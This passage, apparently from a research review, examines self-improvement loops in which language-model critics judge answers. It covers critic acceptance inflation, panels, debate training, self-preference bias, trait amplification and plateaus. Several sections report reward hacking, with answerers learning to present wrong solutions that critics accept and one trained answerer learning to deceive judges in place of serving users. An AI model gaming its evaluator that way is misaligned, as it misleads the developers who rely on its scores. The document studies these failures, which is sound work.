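| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

TruthfulQA is a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The negative gap there means the critic rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. On difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Qwen3-4B was right 64% of the time with reasoning on, and the gap before training was also 0.086. So a hard test doesn't produce a large gap if the model does well on it.

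The gap can be small even when the critic is poor. With reasoning on, the critic still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers. In a three-role loop, a generator trained to write questions that the answerer solves half the time keeps accuracy on the practice questions near 50%, so the largest possible gap stays near 0.5 however much the answerer improves.

The result also appeared with models other than Qwen. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and critic, the acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat. In the other two runs, the acceptance rate didn't rise. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B because that model judged its own answers more strictly, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones at the start.

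The effect also appeared without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, and the same model then picked the solutions it judged best. Choosing from all 16 instead of taking a single solution widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%. Generating more candidates mostly gave the critic more chances to find a wrong program that looked right.

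### Three critics that had to agree

One defence is to accept an answer only if several critics from different companies all accept it. Zhou tried this with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. After training, 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown above still passed all three critics. The average over the three runs was 65%.

The critics had become so lenient that their agreement to accept an answer was only weak evidence that it was correct. Individually, they accepted 90.6%, 56.8% and 91.8% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Because their errors overlapped, all three accepted 55%, barely less than the 56.8% that the strictest critic accepted alone.

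The overlap mattered more before training. The three critics accepted 65.1%, 48.0% and 76.4% of wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 24% of the time, but they did so 44% of the time. Training then raised the share of wrong answers that each critic accepted, although only Qwen had taken part in it. Of the 255 answers that all three accepted after training but not before, 117 had previously been accepted by none of them.

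Zhou explains this by assuming that all the critics respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each critic accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each critic then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three critics would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Because the same answers tend to fool all of them, they accept 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, that share rises to 73%. Majority votes and averages have the same weakness, because a more convincing answer raises every critic's score.

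Using the panel as the training reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen model that played no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%. But the argument applies only to critics that judge by appearance. A program that runs the code, or any critic that judges in another way, can still reject wrong answers that the others accept.

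### Making the critic answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these problems on its own, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it accepted the wrong answers. Seeing an answer first seems to have led it to judge whether that answer looked right. When told to solve the problem before judging, and to reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a set of 128 questions.

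Zhou then required the critic to write its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the answerer's only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, about one accepted mistake in a sample of this size. The critic could see the answerer's solution in both versions. With the same requirement, a Llama critic accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

A critic that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. This gives a second bound:

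false-positive rate ≤ 1 − critic's accuracy on the questions the answerer got wrong

For Qwen3-4B, the bound was about 7%. The critic that was merely told to solve the problem first exceeded this bound tenfold, so the answer it was shown must have influenced it.

A stricter version hides the answerer's solution until the critic has finished solving the problem itself. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. It also prevented the inflation in all three Gemma runs that used it. However, the critic that solved each problem in the Gemma experiment could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the ordinary critic could write only 256, so some of that benefit may have come from extra computation. As with the control, preventing inflation did not raise accuracy much.

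This remedy works only if the critic can solve the problems itself. In the programming experiment, having the critic commit to its own solution first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for tasks such as writing eulogies.

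Having the critic answer first prevents the answerer's response from influencing it, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both models share. A critic that overlooks the tap will get 30 minutes itself and then accept the answerer's 30 minutes. Suppose a critic is right on half of the questions that the answerer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the answerer on 60% of the rest, the rate Kim and colleagues found on Helm. It would accept 30% of wrong answers even if it always answered first. Zhou's figures are so low because the critic was allowed to reason and the answerer was not, which made their errors very different. A loop with two equally capable models working on questions at the limit of their ability would probably benefit less.

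### Adding an opponent

A critic that overlooks the tap may still see that it matters once someone mentions it. In debate training, a second player tries to point out such errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to act both as the answerer and as an opponent that argues against the answerer's solution. The critic was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Its weights stayed fixed, and it never saw the correct answers.

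The critic judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the answerer's reward was 0.75 and the opponent's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained one answerer without an opponent and another whose reward was based on the correct answers.

Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The answerer had learned to present solutions in ways the critic accepted whether or not the mathematics was correct, and the critic's verdicts became less accurate. With an opponent, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the opponent closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This may be more useful than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer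 key can't tell when to stop training.

Some of the extra stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which scales each update, to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the answerer to solve problems. Both changes would delay exploitation even if the opponent's arguments were useless, but they don't obviously explain the higher peak.

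An opponent can exploit the critic too. In early experiments, the opponent wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every exchange, because the critic favoured length. Limiting each criticism to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, the opponent learned to attack nearly all of them, because it was rewarded only for verdicts against the answerer.

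The critic's weakness limits what an opponent can achieve. When the researchers trained a model to judge solutions using the correct answers, it learned to do so accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the frozen critic of the truth. They also weakened the critic by switching off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words. Exploitation then began sooner, but letting the answerer reply to the opponent made up for much of the difference.

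The answerer and the opponent share weights, so a mistake the model can't recognise in either role will go undetected. Kenton and colleagues do not know why accuracy levelled off below the level reached using the correct answers. They tested only mathematics, where a precise objection can settle a dispute. In a debate about a eulogy, the more persuasive side may not have the better case.

### Critics that reason before they score

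The critic can also write out its reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests with no single correct answer. They treated a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these critics gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Each critic's scores then served as the reward for training an answerer, and gpt-oss-120b separately scored the trained answerers' responses.

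With the direct critics, the training reward rose almost to the maximum, but the separate scores eventually fell. Larger critics delayed the decline, but it occurred at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With the best reasoning critics, both scores kept rising. The table shows how closely four critics' scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b's on a fixed test, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

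| Critic | Agreement | Separate scores in later training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, direct, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The critic with the highest agreement on a fixed test still failed in training. The test contains ordinary responses, whereas training pushes the answerer toward unusual ones that the critic misjudges. Critics that wrote about 40 or 200 tokens of reasoning produced worse answerers on average than one that wrote nearly 1,000.

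The high separate scores were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from one highly rated answerer, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to deceive critics instead of doing what users asked. It did this in every response they inspected. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions, even to warn it about this behaviour, did not solve the problem.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a critic from outside the experiment. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this small answerer scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Answerers based on two Qwen models did not do as well. The critic that learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, so an answerer trained to exploit one could also exploit the other. That would explain the high score from GPT-4.1 only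 if the weakness is common among language models. If the researchers had relied on the scores without reading the responses, they would have reported a large improvement.

### Rules for part of the reward

A program doesn't share a language model's errors, and systems that check answers by running code take advantage of this. When a program can check only part of the work, developers can combine it with a critic. The Qwen Team (2026) did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* while training a model to predict how software would respond to an agent, such as what a terminal would display after a command. A language-model critic scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and the system multiplied the average by 5. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave it 25 if correct and 0 if wrong.

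The Qwen Team combined the critic and the program at a ratio of nine to one, after finding that the model had learned to add favourable comments about its own output. These comments raised the critic's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team credits the program's checks with reducing this problem, but it also gave the critic only the prediction and told it to require an exact match wherever the output was predictable. How much the program contributed on its own is therefore uncertain.

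If the ratio is a weighting within each reward, the program has little influence. Suppose the critic gives a wrong prediction 5 on every quality and a correct one 4. The wrong prediction gets 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 0 = 22.5 and the correct one gets 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5, so training would favour the wrong one. The program can outweigh the critic only when the critic's average scores for the two predictions differ by less than about 0.56 points out of five. Multiplying the critic's score by the program's pass or fail, much as Shao and colleagues multiplied by their meta-verifier's rating, would give the wrong prediction a reward of zero.

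## How repeated selection amplifies tastes and social bias

Suppose a generator asks for a eulogy, and the answerer writes some plain ones and some ornate ones. Neither style is wrong, so a critic's preference for one can't be detected by checking its choices against an answer key. If the critic slightly favours ornate eulogies, the next answerer trains on a few more of them and writes a few more. The critic then selects from a batch that already contains more of the style it favours.

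### How a small preference compounds

Let the critic accept ornate eulogies 1.2 times as often as plain ones, and let the next model reproduce the accepted mix exactly. As with the filtering of wrong answers, each round multiplies the odds, which here are the number of ornate eulogies for every plain one:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (acceptance ratio)ⁿ

If half the eulogies are ornate at the start, the odds are 1. After five rounds they are 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so 71% of the eulogies are ornate. The table shows the ornate share for this critic and two others.

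| Acceptance ratio | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The arithmetic is the same for a political slant, or for stories in which the nurse is always a woman. If the critic accepts texts with a trait 1.2 times as often as texts without it, the trait would grow from 5% of texts to 25% after ten rounds. A developer could easily miss the cause. If the critic accepts 60% of ornate eulogies and 50% of plain ones, a test on 100 of each will usually not show a statistically significant difference.

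Real loops can depart from this calculation in several ways, such as by including outside data. Suppose a fifth of each round's training data comes from outside the loop, bypasses the critic and is half ornate. The ornate share then levels off at about 66%. If half the data comes from outside, the ornate share levels off below 55%.

A model may also learn the accepted mix only partly. If each round moves the model halfway from its current mix to the accepted one, the ornate share keeps growing, but more slowly, reaching 61% after five rounds and 71% after ten. If each round instead restarts from the original model and moves it halfway to the accepted mix, the share again levels off below 55%, because the original model acts like outside data.

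A second critic can cancel the effect if it has the opposite taste. Suppose each eulogy has to pass both critics, and the new one accepts plain eulogies 1.2 times as often as ornate ones. Both styles then pass equally often. But if the new critic has the same taste as the old one, ornate eulogies pass 1.44 times as often as plain ones, and their share reaches 86% in five rounds instead of ten.

### Do critics favour their own writing?

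The most studied taste is self-preference, a critic's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, recount two early findings from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models recognise and favour their own text, and that the two tendencies are correlated. Wenda Xu and colleagues found that the bias grows when a model repeatedly revises its own work.

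A good model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, so later studies have tried to separate bias from merit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured how much more often a critic chose its own response than a group of three other language models chose that response. When Qwen2.5 critics compared their own responses with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the excess was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest critic, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The large figure may reflect poor judgment more than bias. A critic that chose at random would pick its own response half the time, which would look like strong self-preference if the rival's responses were much better.

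Checklists with objective items might be expected to remove the bias, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that they don't always do so. They looked only at items that a response had failed according to a program, and calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a critic passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

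A critic that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On IFEval, a test with instructions such as "no commas", 11 of 12 critics had a ratio above 1, but only two had ratios that were statistically significantly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, where the critics predicted whether programs would pass particular tests, eight of the 12 did, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20.

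GPT-5 judged 97% of the LiveCodeBench items correctly, so this ratio is based on a small number of errors. Some of those errors may have occurred because GPT-5 misread the same problem both when writing the program and when judging it, rather than because it favors its own code. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how difficult they were for all 12 critics to judge, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio therefore can't be explained by GPT-5's programs being harder for every critic to judge, but misreadings specific to GPT-5 could still contribute to it.

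On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective items, GPT-5 rated itself nearly five points out of 100 too high, after adjusting for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11 points, while the two Llama critics graded their own failures more strictly than those of other models. The reference ratings came from a majority vote of five language models, so these figures are less certain than those a program checked.

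Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found just as much variation in the direction of the bias. They had 20 models choose between their own responses and other models' responses of similar quality. Two responses counted as similar if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a quarter of a point of each other, out of ten. Eight of the models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own response whichever response was shown first in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%.

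The baseline is how often the same critic consistently chose a preselected response from a pair written by two other models. This accounts for critics whose choices often change with the order of the responses, but not for a style that appeals to every critic. LongCat may favour its own responses because it recognises features of its own writing, or because they are written in a style that most models favour.

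Guey and Bougault tested instead whether models resist corrections to their own work. Models from four families wrote drafts that broke an instruction, such as writing entirely in capitals, and a program confirmed that a small edit would fix each draft. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these edits, and models that had not written the drafts rejected 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 percentage points fewer rejections by the writers to 2.7 points more, so the experiment detected no self-preference. Guey and Bougault caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and that some of the comparison models were much stricter than others.

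Taken together, these results don't support a general rule that models favour themselves. Some critics do in some tasks, and others do the reverse.

### A taste that models share

Self-preference may matter less in many loops than the dispute suggests. When one model writes all the answers to a question, a critic that gives that model's writing a fixed bonus raises every score in the group equally, and GRPO removes the bonus by subtracting the group's average. A critic's preference for ornate prose remains after the subtraction, because some answers are more ornate than others.

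Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two kinds of taste by reanalysing an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. Żatuchin explained how often a model chose the machine-written description as a sum:

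share = overall average + appeal of the writer + chooser's taste for model-written text + premium for its own text

For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Across all three subjects, the difference was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would very probably have detected a difference of five points, but it could easily have missed one of two or three.

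The taste the models shared was far stronger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. These models are old, and Żatuchin declares a business interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. But the counts come from the original experiment, and the rebuilt results match the published ones.

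One possible cause of the shared taste is familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that critics give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar text should have similar predictions, so familiarity would lead a critic to score both its own writing and another model's writing higher.

Taking the critic from a different company, the usual remedy, can remove a preference for the answerer's own text. But if the new critic favors the same phrasing and layout as the old one, it selects for the same traits. Requiring several such critics to agree makes the selection stronger, as in the example with two critics. Models can share tastes just as they can share factual errors, but no hidden answer key can reveal a shared taste. Only a judge with different tastes can, and in the product experiment those judges were people.

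A critic's taste for GPT-4's text can also weaken the protection that outside data gives, so human writing protects a loop best when it doesn't have to pass the critic. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of human and GPT-4 descriptions, draws random pairs and has a critic keep one from each. A quarter of the pairs contain only GPT-4's text, and half contain one of each. If the critic chooses GPT-4's text in 77% of the mixed pairs, GPT-4's share of the data rises from 50% to 64% in one pass. If it chooses GPT-4's text in 95% of them, the share rises to 73%. People with the taste measured above would lower the share to 43%.

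### Hiding who wrote an answer

If critics favour text that they recognise as their own, disguising it should reduce this bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with questions about long passages. Each critic compared its own answer with another model's, and exactly one of the two was correct. The study focused mainly on cases where the critic's own answer was wrong. In these cases, critics that identified an answer as their own were also more likely to choose it, with a correlation of 0.63.

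Another model then replaced two words in the critic's answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality, but the critics recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. In these cases, Kimi K2's rate of choosing the correct answer rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, for example, and Mistral Small's rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. Both still preferred their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

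Self-preference increased when Mahbub and Feng had the critic rewrite the rival's answer in the critic's own words. They had expected this more thorough disguise to work better, because both answers would have the same style. With no difference in style, the critics relied on content and chose the answer they judged correct. Hiding authorship can therefore reduce a preference for familiar wording, but it can't remove a preference that comes from the critic's judgment of what is correct.

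Mahbub and Feng found the most harmful self-preference in the more capable models, whereas Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger ones. The two results may be compatible, because Mahbub and Feng looked only at cases where the critic was wrong. A more capable model is wrong less often, but it may be more likely to favor its own answer when it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues had more success with changes of style. They had a third model rewrite both responses in the same attractive style, which reduced the excess for an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Their questions were open-ended, so the critic may have been less strongly disposed towards particular answers. This method is better suited to comparing responses than to making training data, because a model trained on the rewritten responses would learn their style.

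Another approach changes how the critic judges. Yang and colleagues had critics choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then go with the majority of those five choices. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average among the critics with large biases.

Training can also reduce the bias in a critic. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had several models answer each question and measured how similar each answer was to the other models' answers. They used the most and least typical answers as a preference pair for DPO. The trained models chose their own wrong answers less often in 17 of 18 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of trivia questions, the rate fell from 70% to 49%. But this training rewards what the models have in common, so it could weaken each model's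 individual taste while strengthening their shared one.

None of these ways of disguising authorship helps when every candidate comes from the same answerer, because the critic then selects answers for the other traits its judgments favor.

### Traits measured over several rounds

The studies of critics above measured single judgments, so they show only that selection could push a model in some direction. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training deteriorate sooner, but they leave testing this to future work. Showing that a bias grows requires training several generations of models. In the Meta-Rewarding loop, for example, the model's preference for judgments with high scores grew from one round to the next.

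Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They trained models on a small set of examples to give them one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then wrote the training data for the next one. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth generation or later as growth.

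With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or faded. They rarely grew, and whether they did depended on small details. In one setting, the belief in luck grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but nearly vanished when they started with 26. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

By contrast, training with DPO often amplified the trait when each round continued from the previous model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. The researchers labelled the latest model's response as better and the original model's as worse, to imitate users who consistently prefer newer outputs.

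These results fit the compounding calculation. Fine-tuning on everything a model writes involves no selection, so the acceptance ratio is 1 and the mix should stay the same. DPO adds a constant preference, which should make the trait grow, and restarting from the original model should limit that growth. But the researchers fixed the preference in advance instead of using a critic's choices, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a real critic's taste would come to dominate.

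As a trait grew, the writing also tended to get worse. Under fine-tuning, one model with a belief in luck ended up writing little except luck-related emojis. Under DPO, responses stayed more coherent, but their sentences became very short. Roe and colleagues see this damage as a natural limit on runaway traits. The limit is weaker if a critic scores the damaged style highly, or if the trait is a political slant, which can be expressed in fluent prose.

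Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that political bias can increase over repeated training of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it would be in a modern loop.

To study social bias, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for five rounds on short professional biographies that the model wrote itself, with no critic selecting them. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. The researchers then tested how accurately the model identified the professions of men and women from real biographies. In the table, a higher gender gap means a larger difference in accuracy between men and women, and general knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice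 test.

| | Gender gap, continued | General knowledge, continued | Gender gap, new | General knowledge, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real biographies | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| After round 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| After round 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| After round 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| After round 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| After round 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

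In both versions, the gap widened in the first round, before general knowledge had fallen much. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of damage appear. With continued biographies, the gap was still much wider after five rounds than at the start. With new ones, it peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting level. This was probably not a recovery, because a model that makes more mistakes about everyone can have a smaller gap. By then, the model did no better on general-knowledge questions than guessing among four options, and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80% to 72%.

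The bias grew without a critic, whereas most of the traits in Roe and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments did not. One possible reason is that sampling is itself a form of selection. Proskurina and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9, and any temperature below 1 makes a model choose its most likely words more often than its own probabilities imply. If the model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 40%, a temperature of 0.9 raises "she" to 61%. If every new model learned the new probabilities exactly, "she" would reach 67% after five rounds. The rise is small, but a critic that also preferred the familiar version would add to it.

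### Traits that pass through a filter

Two findings from 2025 suggest that filtering the training data may not remove every unwanted influence. One is preference leakage. Pombal and colleagues cite Li, Sun and colleagues, who found that critics can favour models trained on data the critics generated. The answerer picks up some of the critic's habits from that data, and the critic then rewards them. In a loop, this can happen even between models from different companies if one has trained on the other's output. A test that uses the same critic would also overstate the improvement.

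Later studies have found that critics can also favour models from their own family. Żatuchin reports that Awuni and colleagues measured an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for such models, even though no critic judged its own output. Philipp and colleagues compared critics with physicians on clinical questions and found same-family advantages of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models. Żatuchin's own analysis found no such advantage between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they were the only related pair, which is too little evidence to settle the question. All of these studies measured single judgments, so they show how a critic could steer a loop towards its own habits but not how far the loop would move in that direction.

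The other finding, cited by Roe and colleagues, is subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a belief to another through training data that never mentions it. A critic that reads the data for signs of the belief would find nothing to reject, and Nvidia's search for phrases such as "our values" would miss it too. The finding concerns transfer from one model to the next, and a belief that is passed on need not grow stronger. Most of the traits in Roe and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments didn't. Developers can still look for the belief by testing each new model's behaviour.

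## Why improvement stops or reverses over rounds

Most loops improve quickly at first and level off within a few rounds, and some then get worse. In *Dr. Zero*, which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, most of the gain came within about 50 training steps, and rounds after the second added little or nothing. In *EvoCoT* (2025), a model writes its own reasoning for questions with known answers. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9, while a weaker Llama model gained slightly in the first round and later declined.

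When Yang and colleagues trained their image-examining agent for eight rounds, its score on one test peaked at 78.5 in round 6 and fell to 72.3 in round 7. They attribute the drop to the generated questions, whose quality fell from 68.5% to 43.6% despite filtering. Worse questions would explain a decline, but they wouldn't explain why the questions got worse or why loops that use a fixed set of good questions also stop improving.

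Some loops keep improving for longer. J-Zero was still improving in its tenth round. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and a second model learns to predict their output. The second model's predictions of natural data improved steadily with more computation. It started with random weights, so it had far more left to learn than a model already trained on much of the web.

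### When the critic can no longer pick out better answers

Training on accepted answers helps only if they are better than the answers the model already gives. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap, where "generation" means answering. For one question whose answers are either right or wrong,

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

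In the tank example, selection raised accuracy from 75% to 86%, so the gap was 11 percentage points. With p as the solve rate, the earlier formulas for filtering give

gap = p(1 − p) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) ÷ acceptance rate

The gap closes if the critic accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones. It also closes if the model nearly always gives the same answer, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, even a perfect critic can't help, because it has no correct answer to accept.

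Song and colleagues measured the gap over several rounds in four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers after writing out its reasoning, and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. When the smallest model judged its answers without writing out its reasoning, the gap closed after one round.

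In the first round, the accuracy of the two smaller models rose by more than selecting better answers could account for, because training also taught them to put answers in the required format. Later rounds made a correct answer more likely within a few attempts but less likely within many. Song and colleagues suspect that the critic fails to recognise rare correct answers, so the model settles on wrong ones.

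They also paired different answerers and critics. The gap was larger with a more capable critic and smaller with a more capable answerer, whose mistakes are harder to spot. An answerer that improves under a fixed critic should therefore learn more slowly over time. Chojecki reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of self-improvement, and advises developers to strengthen the critic when improvement levels off.

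The size of the gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for all four Qwen-2 models tested, although the largest answered 41% correctly. The largest model solved only 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but selecting among its answers added 17 points. The smaller models gained almost nothing on sudoku, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in.

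The result for trivia may depend on how well a model has learned the facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models. The models could recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact, and the gap usually closed as they learned to do both. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the facts faster than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new versions as correct. A critic that did this would let outdated answers back into the training data.

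### Moving towards the critic's beliefs

A closed gap explains why improvement stops, but not why it reverses. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a slightly wrong critic can make the model worse. The paper studies linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. In each round, the model generates data from its current estimate of the coefficients, the critic accepts the points that roughly fit its own estimate, and the model fits new coefficients to those points.

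Yi and colleagues prove that, with enough accepted data in later rounds, the model's coefficients approach the critic's, whatever their starting values. A stricter critic speeds this up but doesn't change the values they approach.

A simpler rule illustrates the effect, though it isn't the rule in their proof. Suppose that the truth is 0, the critic's estimate is 0.3, and each round moves the model halfway to the critic:

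new value = (old value + 0.3) ÷ 2

| Starting value | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.3875 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model that starts at 1.0 improves and then levels off. The one that starts at 0.1 is already more accurate than the critic, so training makes it worse from the first round. The one that starts at −0.5 improves until it reaches the true value, then moves past it and gets worse, although the critic never changes.

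In the regression analysis, an early gain can also come from the critic's filter reducing the large random error of a model fitted to little data. If the critic is only slightly wrong, the model improves at first, but the critic's own error dominates later. If the critic is very wrong, the model gets worse.

Experiments with other kinds of model fit this pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own images that a critic rated most realistic. With a strong critic, the generator improved quickly and levelled off at a score of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The strong critic had been trained on all 60,000, so it brought in a great deal of outside information. With weaker critics, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

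A difference between the critic's standard and the test's can't explain every plateau. In one experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds and trained on the best eighth of them. Its scores rose and then levelled off, even though the critic ranked summaries by the same measure the researchers used to test the model, word overlap with human-written summaries.

The theory assumes a fixed critic, but a critic that trains on its own verdicts can drift. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe a judge that trained on its own verdicts while the responses it judged stayed the same. It accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly everything, the opposite of the inflated acceptance described earlier. The paper gives no figures for this, so the evidence is anecdotal.

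Li, Sun and Deng recommend critics that don't change freely along with the answerer, yet in J-Zero and ECHO a frozen critic held the answerer back. When the critics in those two systems were allowed to change, they learned from something other than their own verdicts. J-Zero labelled pairs of answers by how they were made, and ECHO used scores from the test environment. A changing critic may therefore be safe if something other than its own judgment corrects it.

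### Why stricter checking can backfire

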